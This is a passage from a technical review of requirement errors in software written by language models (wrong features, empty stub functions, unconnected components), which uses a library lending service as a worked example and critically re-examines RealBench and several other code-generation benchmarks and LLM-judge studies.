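# Requirement errors in software written by large language models: wrong features, missing core functions and unconnected components

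## What requirement errors are, with one worked example

A requirement error occurs when delivered software fails to satisfy a stated requirement, whether or not the code runs. People made these errors long before computers wrote programs, but the errors have become a subject of study in their own right because large language models (LLMs) now build whole applications. LLMs are systems trained on large amounts of text to produce prose or code from written instructions. An application built by an LLM can run smoothly even though it has the wrong set of features, a central function left empty, or parts that never call each other.

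A requirement is one stated thing the finished software must do, or a condition it must meet. SEBoK's *System Requirement (glossary)*, from an online reference for systems engineers, quotes an international standard under which system requirements are measurable. This matters because nobody can show that software broke a requirement that can't be checked. The specification is the whole description the model receives, including the requirements and any design, interface or reference material.

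The model produces a repository, the complete set of files that make up the project. It contains components, parts that each have their own job and interface, such as a database layer or a user interface. Components consist largely of functions, named pieces of code that do one job when other code calls them. A placeholder, or stub, is a function or module that has a name and an interface but no working body. Programmers routinely write placeholders while work is under way. In Python, the language of most of the early studies, the usual sign of a placeholder is the word `pass`, which the Python documentation's *6.4 The pass statement* describes as a null operation: "when it is executed, nothing happens".

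A test is a program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the expected one. A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files and run commands, including tests. It repeats these steps until it ends the process itself, and the work may still be incomplete at that point.

### A library's lending service

Suppose a town library gives a coding agent this specification:

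1. Staff can add books to a catalogue and search it.
2. The service records every loan and return, and sets the due date three weeks after the loan.
3. Every night the service finds each loan that is past its due date and not yet returned.
4. It emails the borrower of each overdue book, naming the title and the due date.
5. On the first of each month it produces a report of loans and overdue books.
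6. Only staff can see borrowers' email addresses.

The last item is a condition on the whole service, which engineers call a non-functional requirement. The others describe things the service does.

Imagine first that the agent returns a handsome catalogue, with search results in order of readers' ratings and suggestions for further reading:

```python
def search(catalogue, words):
    hits = [b for b in catalogue if words.lower() in b.title.lower()]
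    return sorted(hits, key=lambda b: b.rating, reverse=True)

def suggest(catalogue, book):
    return [b for b in catalogue if b.subject == book.subject and b is not book]
```

The code is sound, but no function in the repository compares a due date with today's date, so borrowers never hear about overdue books. This is functional misalignment, which means that the software's features differ from those the user requested. The term refers only to features, not to the model's goals or values. It comes from *RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which is also the source of "missing core functionality", in slightly different wording. A requirement that the model did not try to implement is an omission, and this delivery has at least two, the nightly search and the emails.

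Now imagine a delivery with the right features on paper:

```python
def email_borrower(loan):
    """Tell the borrower that this book is overdue."""
    pass

def nightly_job(loans, today):
    for loan in find_overdue(loans, today):
        email_borrower(loan)
```

Every night the service finds the overdue loans, passes each one to `email_borrower` and finishes without an error, but it sends no emails. This is an example of missing core functionality, where a function the software exists to perform is absent, unfinished or empty. Deciding which functions are core takes judgement. A library that commissioned the service to get its books back would surely count the emails as core, but perhaps not the monthly report.

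In a third delivery the finder and the emailer both work:

```python
def find_overdue(loans, today):
    return [l for l in loans if l.due < today and not l.returned]

def email_borrower(loan):
    send_mail(loan.borrower.email, f"{loan.title} was due on {loan.due}")

def nightly_job(loans, today):
    if today.day == 1:
        write_report(loans, today)
```

The nightly job is the only code that starts by itself, and it calls neither of them. This is an integration failure. The components exist but lack a connection, or have mismatched names, data formats, configuration or order of calls. A mismatch can be as hard to notice as an absent call. If the component that records loans stored a library card number in the field the emailer uses for the email address, each component would pass its own tests, but they would fail together.

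### Which checks catch which error

The library can check the program in four ways. Compiling translates the program's text into a form the machine can run and rejects text that breaks the rules of the language. A test of one function runs that function alone. A test of the whole workflow records a loan that fell due yesterday, starts the nightly job and checks whether an email went to the right person. Finally, a person can compare the code with the specification.

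| Delivery | Compiling | Test of one function | Test of the whole workflow | Reading the requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue with no overdue check | Misses it | Misses it, unless the tester worked from the specification | Catches it | Catches it |
| Email function with only `pass` | Misses it | Catches it, if the test looks for a message | Catches it | Catches it, if the reader opens the function |
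| Finder and emailer that nothing calls | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it, if the test starts the nightly job | Catches it, if the reader traces the calls |

Whether a test catches these errors depends on the conditions in the table. A test that checks only whether `email_borrower` finishes without an error will pass on an empty function. A workflow test that calls `find_overdue` itself and feeds the results to `email_borrower` will pass on the unconnected delivery, because the test supplies the missing connection. Tests written from the code alone cannot detect a missing function. Researchers therefore prefer tests written from the specification, and they often hide the tests' source from the model so that it cannot fit the code to them.

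### Neighbouring errors

If the overdue finder contained `l.due <= today`, borrowers would receive their reminder a day early. This would break the stated requirement, "past its due date", and so count as a requirement error under the broad definition. But the feature is present, has a body and is connected, and deleting one character would fix it. The error is wrong logic in a feature the model attempted, so it should be counted separately. *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025), a survey that merged earlier classifications, also separates "Requirement Deviation" from "Incorrect Logical Flow".

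Misunderstood requirements are harder to distinguish from faulty logic in real code. Someone who sees only the finished code often cannot tell whether the model misread a sentence or read it correctly and then reasoned badly. In *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024) had 22 people with a software engineering background classify 5,072 bugs. The group settled on a single class for misunderstanding and faulty logic together, which became the most common class in the study.

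Inventing a library or a setting is a different kind of error from violating a requirement. A model may import a mail package that nobody published, or pass a function a setting it does not accept. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, describe a model that gave Python's standard time-span function a `year` setting it does not have. They class this as a conflict with factual knowledge, separate from violated requirements. Such errors are usually easy to notice because the program stops with a message that shows what is missing.

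A call to an undefined function can leave out the central work, much like an empty function containing only `pass`. Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024), in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, noticed that models struggling with a task sometimes left the main part of it to a helper function that did not exist, usually named with words from the prompt. Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, called `find_path_to_glob`, which it had not defined, to do the entire job of converting file paths. Unlike a `pass`, an undefined name crashes the program.

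A reasonable guess about an unclear request is not a requirement error. The library's specification leaves open whether a borrower should get one reminder or one every night until the book is returned. The model can choose either, and a user who wanted the other should amend the specification. Guessing is unreasonable only where the specification settles the point.

Studies differ in how they treat unclear requests. Dou and colleagues put them in a separate class, "Ambiguous Problems", which made up 0.8% of the tasks in the hardest of three benchmarks and none in the other two. Tambon and colleagues had no such class. When one task's description did not match what its tests required, they labelled every faulty answer a misinterpretation, although each model also produced at least one answer that passed. Any count of misread requirements therefore probably includes some errors caused by the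 people who wrote the requests.

### Hard cases

An empty email function is still a requirement error if the agent tells the user plainly that email does not work yet, because the requirement is unmet. The note helps the user know what to ask for next, and a fair audit would record it separately. The function would not be a requirement error if the user had asked for a first draft with email left for later. The verdict would also change if the specification left out something the function needs, such as the details of the library's mail server. The model could not then have finished the job, though it could have built everything up to that point.

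The opposite case is a placeholder that doesn't look like one. An email function whose only line is `return True` contains no `pass`, and any code that calls it will treat the message as sent. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar real example. The task was to sort a list of numbers, reverse it and spell out each digit as a word, and the model CodeGen-16B wrote a function that always returns an empty list. Searching a repository for `pass` will miss such a function, but it will find harmless lines, because Python requires a statement even where doing nothing is correct.

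An extra feature is a requirement error only if it breaks or displaces something the user asked for. If the software meets all six of the library's requirements and its catalogue also shows star ratings, there is no requirement error, even though its features differ from those in the specification. A ratings page that printed readers' email addresses would be an error, because it would violate the last requirement on the list.

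Tambon and colleagues made the same distinction. Their class "Non-Prompted Consideration" covers unrequested additions that lead to errors. In their leading example, the task was to return a program's option flags as one line of text. Codex sorted the flags before joining them, which made the answer wrong. The class accounted for 8.15% of all their labels but 11.76% of those for Codex, the strongest of the three models they studied.

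### The error taxonomies of 2024

Software engineers classified human programming faults with schemes such as Orthogonal Defect Classification well before language models wrote code. In 2024, several research teams built similar schemes for generated code, nearly always from single short functions. These schemes already included categories for wrong and missing functionality.

| Study | Material | Closest class to wrong functionality | Closest class to missing functionality |
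|---|---|---|---|
| Tambon and colleagues | 333 faulty functions from three models | Misinterpretation (20.77% of labels) | Incomplete Generation (9.57%) |
| Wang and colleagues | 557 wrong solutions from six models | Wrong (logical) direction | Meaningless code snippet; missing multiple steps |
| Dou and colleagues | 5,072 bugs from seven models | Misunderstanding and Logic Error | No class of its own |
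| Zhang and colleagues | 230 tasks from real projects, six models | Wrong Functionality | Missing Functionality (36.66% together with Wrong Functionality) |

The percentages are not comparable across rows because the tasks, models and labels all differ. The schemes classify an empty function differently, for example. Tambon and colleagues count a bare `pass` as incomplete generation, along with functions that break off in the middle. Wang and colleagues put it under "Garbage Code". Lee and colleagues mention empty function bodies under "Code Smell", a heading for untidy code that they consider harmless to security and performance. The choice of label hardly matters for a short exercise, since an empty answer fails anyway. In the lending service, however, the "Code Smell" label would class the loss of every overdue notice as untidy code.

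*Fixing Function-Level Code Generation Errors for Foundation Large Language Models* (2024) examined which of these errors a program could correct automatically. It found that empty functions and missing content follow a regular pattern and occur in predictable places. They are still hard to repair automatically because the crucial code is missing and a repair tool has nothing to work from.

These studies also established that code with errors of meaning usually runs without failing. Wang and colleagues found that most of the wrong solutions compiled and ran. Dou and colleagues found that, on the hardest benchmark, GPT-4 wrote code with Python syntax errors for 1.2% of the problems and code that ran but gave wrong results for 39.3%. Errors that don't stop a program are hard to study. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, analyzed 86,726 faulty programs, by their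 account the largest analysis of its kind, but included only code that failed to compile or crashed. They left out wrong outputs because judging those requires reasoning about what the program was supposed to do. Their data would therefore exclude all three faulty lending services.

The models in the 2024 studies are now several generations old, and empty functions were already becoming rare in short exercises. In the sample of Wang and colleagues, meaningless snippets made up between 7% and 25% of the wrong solutions from the four weaker models, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote none. The length of the task description still mattered. Among failed tasks with descriptions of more than 150 words, 64% of the answers across all six models were garbage code, a category that also includes code that takes a completely wrong approach. A specification for a whole application is usually far longer than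 150 words.

### What changes when the output is a whole project

A single-function exercise gives the model the function's name, inputs and description, so the model only has to write the body. When asked for a whole project, the model must also choose which features to build, how to divide them into components and how to connect those components. Functional misalignment in the full sense, a polished product with the wrong contents, can occur only when the model makes these choices.

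Connections between components are the other new source of error. Tambon and colleagues left out functions that depend on other code in the same project, because they judged that the short description would not give even a human programmer enough information. Zhang and colleagues kept them, and attributed 24.56% of the errors they found to conflicts with the surrounding project. In one case a model called `generate_default_schema()` where the project's function was named `generate_default_observer_schema_dict()`. Human developers had already written one side of that connection correctly, whereas a model that writes the whole repository has to write both sides and join them. With *n* components, at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs need to agree, which is 10 pairs for five components and 190 for twenty, though most pairs in a real program never interact.

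A missing function can also go unnoticed when the code around it works. A short exercise with an empty body fails at once because there is nothing else to run. In the lending service, an empty email function sits among dozens that work. The catalogue loads and the loans appear on the screen, so it may be weeks before a librarian notices that no books are coming back.

A model is also less likely to meet every requirement when a project has more of them. If it met each requirement independently with probability 0.95, it would meet all six of the library's requirements with probability 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, and all fifty of a larger service's with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08. In practice requirements are not independent, since a missing overdue finder also breaks the emails and half of the monthly report. Even so, a model that meets nearly all its requirements can still almost never deliver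 a complete project.

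## RealBench: whole repositories generated from requirements and design diagrams

Li and colleagues had six language models from 2024 and 2025 write the 61 Python repositories in their benchmark, RealBench, then scored the results and read through the failures. Each model had one attempt at each repository and could not run its code, so the scores are a poor guide to coding agents, which can test and repair their work.

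### What the models received

The repositories came from GitHub and covered 20 common programming topics. Li and colleagues sorted them by length: 14 had under 500 lines of code, 17 had 500 to 1,000, 20 had 1,000 to 2,000, and 10 were longer. All dated from December 2024 or later, to keep the original code out of the models' training data. But three of the six models came out in April or May 2025 and may have been trained on some of it.

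For each repository, the models received a plain-language description of its purpose and a design in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for software diagrams. The package diagram lists the main modules, what each offers to the others and which module imports which. The far more detailed class diagram names every class and method, with parameters, types and a short description of what each does. A class groups data with the functions, called methods, that work on it. For the library's lending service, a package diagram would show that the loans module imports the email module, and a class diagram would list `email_borrower`, its `loan` parameter and a line on what it does.

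Li and colleagues argue that this resembles industrial practice, where developers often work from a design. However, they started from finished repositories, took the requirements from the project's documentation or wrote them from the code, and used an analysis program to draw the diagrams. The design is therefore a detailed record of one existing solution, and the model's job was close to reconstructing it. They also describe earlier repository-level benchmarks as offering only text requirements, but *Prompting Large Language Models to Tackle the Full Software Development Lifecycle* (2024) had already included class and sequence diagrams in a project-level benchmark.

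The prompt gave the model the role of a senior Python programmer and instructed it to write an entire project, with the necessary imports and no explanation. It included no instruction to complete function bodies or avoid placeholders. A model could note unfinished work only in a code comment.

### Three ways of generating, five measures

In all-at-once generation, the model writes every file in a single answer. In file-by-file generation, it gets a separate request for each file, and each request includes the requirements and the design. The third method adds retrieved code to these requests, namely the earlier files that the new file is supposed to import. When this made the prompt too long for a model, the researchers cut the retrieved files.

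Li and colleagues call file-by-file generation "incremental", but other studies use the word differently. In *ClassEval-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of single classes, "incremental" means that the model sees the code it has written so far, a usage that goes back to a 2023 study. "Compositional" there means that the model writes each piece without seeing the others. RealBench's file-by-file method, as described, is compositional in this sense, so the files can fit together only because each follows the same design.

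The researchers ran each method with both diagrams and again with the package diagram alone, which comes to 2,196 generated repositories. They scored them on five measures:

- Completion rate is the share of classes, functions and methods that the model generated.
- Execution rate is the share that ran successfully.
- Test pass rate is the share of tests that passed.
- The requirement rating, from 0 to 4, is a person's judgement of how well the repository matches the stated requirements.
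- The architecture rating, also from 0 to 4, does the same for the design.

For the two ratings, an AI documentation tool described each generated repository. One participant corrected the description, and another then compared it with the original requirements and class diagram. Li and colleagues do not report how closely two raters would have agreed.

It is unclear whether the completion rate counts empty methods. The definition refers to components "generated", which could include an empty method, yet the researchers list empty bodies among the completion errors. A reader also cannot subtract the execution rate from the completion rate, because the two apparently have different bases. Li and colleagues write that completion is always higher than execution, but on the smallest repositories, written all at once, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B has a completion rate of 34.60% and an execution rate of 57.31%.

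The tests, about 50 per repository, check single functions, methods and whole classes, but none runs a complete application. The function tests check only the returned value, so the lending service's empty `email_borrower`, which has no value to return, would pass.

### Parts that exist and parts that work

On the largest repositories, file-by-file generation completed 78.34% of the components (the published average is 78.43%), had an execution rate of 38.21%, and passed 13.36% of the tests. All-at-once generation completed 64.33% of the components, had an execution rate of 33.36%, and passed 5.81% of the tests.

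The gap is clearer in the results for individual models. When GPT-4o wrote the largest repositories all at once, it completed 92.15% of the components and had an execution rate of 81.45%, but passed only 13.51% of the tests. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the smallest repositories file by file, it completed every component, so checking the code against a list of expected names would have found nothing missing. Yet it passed only 5.64% of the tests, and its requirement rating was 0.25 out of 4.

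In the test logs, 54.3% of the errors were assertion errors, which in Python mean that a check failed, usually because the result was wrong. Another 14.3% were type errors, often from calls whose arguments did not fit the function. Syntax and indentation errors made up 9.1%. Li and colleagues blame "grammar and logic errors" for the poor quality of the modules, but by these figures grammar played a small part.

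Li and colleagues also write that test scores fall from over 40% on the smallest repositories to under 15% on the largest. Only DeepSeek-V3 exceeded 40%, with 43.13% all at once and 41.85% with retrieved code. The all-at-once average for the smallest repositories was 25.48%, and the averages do not fall steadily with size:

| Lines of code | Average number of files | Functions and methods that need no other code | Tests passed, all at once | Tests passed, file by file | Tests passed, with retrieved code |
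|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 2.86 | 70.59% | 25.48% | 21.79% | 21.76% |
| 500 to 1,000 | 6.23 | 36.93% | 7.30% | 6.33% | 5.66% |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 3.60 | 45.16% | 16.38% | 23.88% | 15.85% |
| Over 2,000 | 22.57 | 26.23% | 5.81% | 13.36% | 11.40% |

Repositories of 500 to 1,000 lines were harder than those twice as long. The shorter ones also had more files and fewer standalone functions. When models generated the whole repository at once, scores across the four size groups rose as the share of standalone functions rose and the number of files fell. This suggests that connections between parts matter more than length. But the evidence comes from only four groups of different projects, and the scores for file-by-file generation do not follow the pattern.

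### All at once or file by file

Li and colleagues recommend generating a repository all at once if it has fewer than 1,000 lines and file by file if it has more. All-at-once generation leads by 3.7 percentage points in the smallest size group and by one point in the next. File-by-file generation leads by about 7.5 points in each of the two larger groups.

On the largest repositories, nearly all of the advantage of working file by file came from four models. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 2.21% to 14.62%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and the two Qwen models gained between 9 and 12 points. GPT-4o gained 2 points and Claude Sonnet 4 less than one. Li and colleagues suggest that models are weak at long answers. They cite *LongProc* (2025), in which all 23 models tested had trouble producing reliable output at 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). At a rough ten tokens per line, the largest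 repositories would need about three times that. Providers' caps on answer length could also explain the advantage, but Li and colleagues do not say whether any model reached its cap. With either cause, the advantage would shrink as models get better at long output.

File-by-file generation does less well in the human ratings than in the tests. On the smallest repositories, the models completed 95.68% of the components file by file and 65.77% all at once, but the requirement ratings were 1.43 and 2.60 respectively. For repositories above 1,000 lines, the ratings agree with the tests. When models write a small program file by file, they may produce the listed components but fulfil the program's purpose less well than when they write it all at once.

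Such rankings can also depend on the quality of the benchmark. *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes* (2026) repeated a comparison on single classes after cleaning up faulty specifications and tests. DeepSeek-V3's success rate in step-by-step generation, where it could see its earlier code, doubled from 0.23 to 0.46, nearly matching the 0.47 for generating the whole class at once. Generating each piece without showing the model the others generally remained worse than both, because the pieces used names and shared data inconsistently.

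### Checking the reported averages

Most of the averages that Li and colleagues report match their detailed tables. The overall figures are averages of the four size groups, so the 10 largest repositories together count as much as the 20 in the next-largest group. The average test pass rate is 13.74% for all-at-once generation, 16.34% for file-by-file generation and 13.67% for generation with retrieved code. Weighting by the number of repositories gives 14.2%, 16.8% and 13.6%, respectively. All-at-once generation and retrieval are practically tied on tests, although Li and colleagues rank all-at-once generation higher.

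A few numbers do not match:

| Figure | As reported | From the detailed tables |
|---|---|---|
| Completion, largest repositories, file by file | 78.43% | 78.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3's test score, smallest repositories, file by file | 11.18% | 17.18% |
| Best average execution rate of any model | 45.00% | 63.15% (Claude Sonnet 4, file by file) |
| Best average test score of any model | 19.39% | 19.47% (Qwen3, file by file) |
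| Best average requirement rating of any model | 2.29 | 2.04 (GPT-4o, all at once) |
| Average test score, file by file, without class diagrams | 3.60% | 4.11% |

The largest error is in the execution rate, and correcting it widens the gap between how much of the code runs and how much works. None of the other errors changes a conclusion.

### What the researchers found in the code

The main example of functional misalignment is a "Chroma Auditor". The requirement was for a tool to check the text chunks and metadata in vector databases, which store text as lists of numbers so that programs can search it by meaning. The generated program could create and delete collections and clean up orphaned identifiers, but it did no auditing.

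Li and colleagues describe unfinished central modules and placeholders under missing core functionality, but name no example there. Elsewhere, they illustrate empty method bodies with a class called `AutonomousNavigation`. It stores a starting position, but its methods for calculating a direction, moving and recognising the destination contain only `pass`.

Their third kind of requirement error is a broken non-functional requirement. In one example, a user wanted a modular tool to check changes to a database's structure and stop unsafe operations. The generated tool ran external commands in a way that could let an attacker inject their own, and it did not work on Windows.

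In another repository, the modules `quantum_comm` and `entanglement_manager` each began by importing the other. When Python started loading `quantum_comm`, it had to load `entanglement_manager`, which needed a class that `quantum_comm` had not yet defined. This circular import, an integration failure, prevented the project from starting. A less obvious mismatch occurred in a school registration system that accepted two data formats for students but only one for teachers.

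The example of missing and redundant modules is harder to judge. The design called for a function named `directory_to_markdown`, but the model instead wrote `generate_markdown_structure`, `write_markdown_file` and a function for reading command-line options. Li and colleagues call these additions needless. Judging by their names, they may divide the missing function's work between them. That would still depart from the design, and tests that call the original function would fail, but the user might get a working tool.

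At least one of the published cases looks mistaken. Li and colleagues fault a program for calling `decode()` on the output of Python's `check_output` because, they say, the output is already text. By default it is raw bytes, and `decode()` is the correct way to convert them to text. The case concerns an execution error, not a requirement error, but the mistake is a reason for caution about explanations based on reading cases.

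### Are workflows with several components too hard?

Li and colleagues attribute missing core functionality to the models, which they say "cannot handle complex workflows" that need several components to work together. They suggest that functional misalignment occurs when the main goal gets lost in the technical detail of long prompts. Both explanations are conjectures. They did not count how often each requirement error occurred or compare its frequency across models, prompt lengths or generation methods.

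The lower scores on repositories with more interdependent code fit the explanation about workflows, but the printed example of empty bodies does not fit it well. Moving and checking for arrival are small jobs inside one class, and nothing in the example shows that they depend on another component. The bodies may be empty because the model was shortening a long answer, or because it treated the diagram as a request for an outline, which the prompt did not rule out. A count of empty bodies under each generation method could have helped separate these explanations, since file-by-file generation keeps each answer short. The tests cannot separate them either, because they don't check anything above the class level.

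"Cannot" is too strong for newer systems. In *PolyCodeEval*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 58 software specifications in five programming languages to two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Starting from an empty folder, Codex produced 12 complete repositories that passed every test, and Claude Code produced 13. The tests ran through public interfaces such as the command line. The repositories that could be built passed about 90% of their tests on average. More than three-quarters of the attempts did not produce a fully correct repository, but many of these failed only a few tests or had faults in the build.

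### Does technical detail hide the goal?

If detail were mainly a distraction, taking away the class diagrams should have helped, because it made the prompt much shorter. Every average got worse:

| Method | Completion, with and without class diagrams | Execution | Tests passed | Requirement rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 63.6% → 40.2% | 37.4% → 23.0% | 13.7% → 6.3% | 1.77 → 0.98 |
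| File by file | 83.2% → 46.1% | 51.6% → 16.5% | 16.3% → 4.1% | 1.54 → 0.75 |
| File by file with retrieved code | 69.2% → 26.9% | 37.9% → 13.0% | 13.7% → 6.2% | 1.52 → 0.82 |

This counts against the simple claim that shorter prompts keep a model on target. It does not refute the conjecture, because the class diagrams added useful information as well as length. They described what each class and method should do, so removing them removed part of the specification. A model that isn't told that a class should audit metadata is less likely to build an auditor. The detail could be both helping and distracting the model, with the help outweighing the harm.

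Removing the class diagrams also reversed the ranking of the methods. Without them, file-by-file generation passed fewer tests than all-at-once generation, even on the largest repositories, where it scored 1.62% against 4.95%. This makes sense if the model wrote each file without seeing the others, because without the class diagram it would have had to guess the names used in other files and the inputs they accepted. The recommendation to build large repositories file by file therefore holds only where a detailed design already exists.

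Adding retrieved code to the prompt also lowered the average test score, from 16.34% to 13.67%. Li and colleagues suspect that models make poor use of long inputs. They also noticed models merging the retrieved and new code into one module, which breaks the design regardless of prompt length. The two Qwen models account for most of the decline, with Qwen3 falling from 19.5% to 5.3%. GPT-4o passed slightly fewer tests with retrieved code, while Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 passed more, but execution rates fell for all six models. The requirement rating hardly changed, from 1.54 to 1.52, so there is little sign that the extra code made models worse at meeting the user's requirements.

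### Why test scores cannot settle it

RealBench's tests call functions by the names and parameters used in the original repository. If the lending service's design specifies `email_borrower(loan)`, a model that has not seen the class diagram might write `send_reminder(loan)` and use that name throughout. The program would still email borrowers, but every test of `email_borrower` would fail. Part of the drop in test scores without class diagrams must therefore come from names the model could not have known.

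He, Chen and Cao (2026), in *From What to How*, show how large this effect can be. They wrote 30 small Java projects by hand and gave seven models, released between November 2023 and January 2025, different amounts of design detail. The most detailed form was a code skeleton, the original program with the bodies of its core methods removed. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the seven:

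| Supplied with the requirements | Original method names that the model reproduced | Chance that one answer passes every test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | 0% |
| Method names | 91% | 0% |
| Class diagram | 88% | 3% |
| Code skeleton | 99% | 54% |
| Class diagram and code skeleton | 99% | 50% |

He and colleagues attribute the low scores without a skeleton mainly to missing or mismatched classes and methods that the tests call. In one case, the design specified `calculateTotalPrice()`, but DeepSeek-R1 named its method `calculateTotalArtworkPrice()`, and that difference alone was enough to fail the test. Other failures changed what the program could do. One design for a conference system let the same person be both an author and a reviewer, but a model rearranged the classes so that each user could have only one role. A test score counts both cases as failures, although only the second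 would affect the program's users.

Adding the class diagram made little difference when models already had the skeleton. It raised the chance of passing for three models, lowered it for two and left two unchanged. For these small projects, models mostly needed the exact interface from the design. This doesn't fully carry over to RealBench. Its human requirement ratings don't depend on matching function names, yet they fell by almost half without the class diagrams. The ratings are better evidence than the tests are that the diagrams helped models build the right thing, although only one person gave each rating.

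Yang and colleagues reduced the naming problem by testing through public interfaces, and they too compared generation with and without a skeleton. With the skeleton, each agent got a net five more of its 58 repositories fully correct, a gain of 8.6 percentage points. But the share that could be built fell by 12 points to 62.1% for Claude Code and by 3.5 points to 60.3% for Codex. A skeleton specifies what each part should do, but the agent's code must then fit every file and dependency in it. For Claude Code, the share of Java repositories that could be built fell from 81.8% to 27.3%. In Python, the language of RealBench, the number that could be built did not fall for either agent, and both got more repositories fully correct.

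In a separate comparison, Yang and colleagues found that models did better when they wrote a function as part of its whole file, alongside related functions, than when they wrote it alone. The share of functions passing all their tests rose from 50.1% to 55.0% for GPT-5.4 and from 40.2% to 51.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nearby code that shows how a program's parts behave can evidently help, even though whole retrieved files lowered the average in RealBench.

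The earlier *JavaBench* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), whose measures Li and colleagues adapted, found that models completed Java projects better when they saw the signatures of other methods (names, parameters and return types) than when they saw the whole project skeleton or only the class in question. But the researchers had to truncate 53.3% of the full-length contexts to fit the models of the time, so the full skeleton may have done worse because parts of it were missing. *DeepCode* (2025), a system for generating repositories, uses a similar idea. After writing each file, it clears the working context and keeps a structured summary that records what the file depends on and which unwritten files will probably use it.

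To test whether surplus detail causes functional misalignment, researchers would have to add unnecessary text while keeping the requirements and interfaces constant. They would also have to judge the finished program's features, not just its function names. RealBench changed the prompt's length and useful content together. Experiments that directly vary length or the number of instructions can avoid this problem.

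## Checking agent-built projects one requirement at a time

RealBench's tests called functions by the names used in one existing program, so they could not always distinguish a missing feature from one with a different name. In an audit by requirement, an auditor goes through the user's list of requirements and decides whether the delivered program meets each one, regardless of its internal names and structure. The project's completion rate is the share of requirements met, and the auditor can sort the unmet ones by what went wrong.

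### Four ways to decide

The library's fourth requirement is that the service emails the borrower of each overdue book, naming the title and the due date. An auditor could check this with migrated tests, an LLM judge, a browser scenario or a human expert.

Migrated tests come from an existing program that already meets the requirement. A second agent rewrites them to call the names used in the new program, without changing the program itself. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this method in E2EDevBench, a benchmark of 50 projects. The method deals with the naming problem, but many tests can be lost. The original projects had about 120 tests each, and the migrated sets averaged about 25.

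An LLM judge reads the requirement and the code, and sometimes the test results, and labels the requirement "implemented" or "not implemented". Zeng and colleagues ran the judge three times on each requirement and counted it as met only if all three labels were "implemented". Requirements with split results stayed in the total, so they lowered the score. A judge can assess requirements that no test covers, but it may accept a function that looks right and does not work.

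A browser scenario is a script that imitates a user, for example by opening a page, clicking a button and checking what appears. *E2EDev* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a separate benchmark despite its similar name, has 703 scenarios for 244 requirements in 46 web projects. A requirement counts as met only if all of its scenarios pass. The specification tells the model which label to give each page element so that the script can find it. The results are repeatable, but a script can miss errors. In one published example, a piano must play a note when the user clicks a key, but the step that should check for the sound contains only `pass`, which does nothing, so the step would succeed even if the piano were silent.

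Human experts can use the program, read its code and recognise a feature even when it takes an unexpected form. But they are slow and expensive, so researchers mostly have them check the other methods or classify failures.

### How well the judges agree with people

Raw agreement between a judge and a person can look better than it is. If a program meets half of its requirements, two people answering by coin toss would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

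κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When pₑ is 0.5, agreement on 80% of items gives a kappa of 0.6.

Zeng and colleagues had three computer science graduate students assess 546 requirements from 10 generated projects. Three studies from 2026 made similar comparisons. *ProjDevBench* covers violations of explicit requirements in complete projects, *ANCHOR* covers constraints on agents working in existing repositories, and *JoyFrontBench*, by Qiao, Wang and colleagues, covers individual criteria for web applications.

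| Study | Items compared | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 546 requirements | 76% to 84%, depending on the student | Not given |
| *ProjDevBench* | Violations of explicit requirements | 85.2% | 0.71 |
| *ANCHOR* | 480 checklist items | 89.4% | 0.78 |
| Qiao and colleagues | 726 criteria | 83.5% | 0.65 |

The students in the first study agreed with each other on 78% to 88% of requirements, and the judge agreed with them nearly as often. For the browser scenarios in E2EDev, the kappa for agreement with human inspectors was 0.74, compared with 0.86 between inspectors.

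These judges therefore disagree with people on between a tenth and a quarter of the items. An average over hundreds of requirements can still be accurate if the wrong passes and wrong failures roughly cancel out. They nearly did in JoyFrontBench, where the judge's project scores averaged 0.036 higher than the human ones on a scale from 0 to 1. A verdict on a whole application is less reliable because it combines many smaller ones. If ten criteria all had to pass, and each verdict independently had a 0.835 probability of being right, all ten would be right only about 16% of the time. Qiao and colleagues did not compare their verdicts on whole applications with human ones.

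Judges also miss requirements, the same mistake they are meant to detect. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a judge graded code changes against written criteria and disagreed with the human consensus on 25 of them. In 10 of those 25, it had overlooked or failed to apply a listed criterion. Human raters made the same mistake in 15 of the cases where they disagreed with each other, and the judge's errors were often on cases that people also found hard. Agreement between a judge and a person is therefore weaker evidence when the requirement is easy to miss.

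Another weakness of E2EDevBench is that Gemini 2.5 Pro helped write the requirements, built many of the projects, migrated the tests and judged the results. If the model tends to skip a certain kind of clause when building, it may also skip it when judging, which would inflate the score. The comparison with the students is reassuring, but it covers only 10 projects.

### Half the requirements of 50 Python projects

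Zeng and colleagues took their 50 projects from PyPI, the public collection of Python packages, choosing ten from each quarter between early 2024 and early 2025. The originals averaged 19 files and about 2,000 lines of code. A model drafted a requirements document for each project from its code and documentation, and people corrected the draft. The agents received this document without diagrams, tests or a code skeleton. Unlike the models in RealBench, the agents could run commands and repair their work, taking up to 200 steps.

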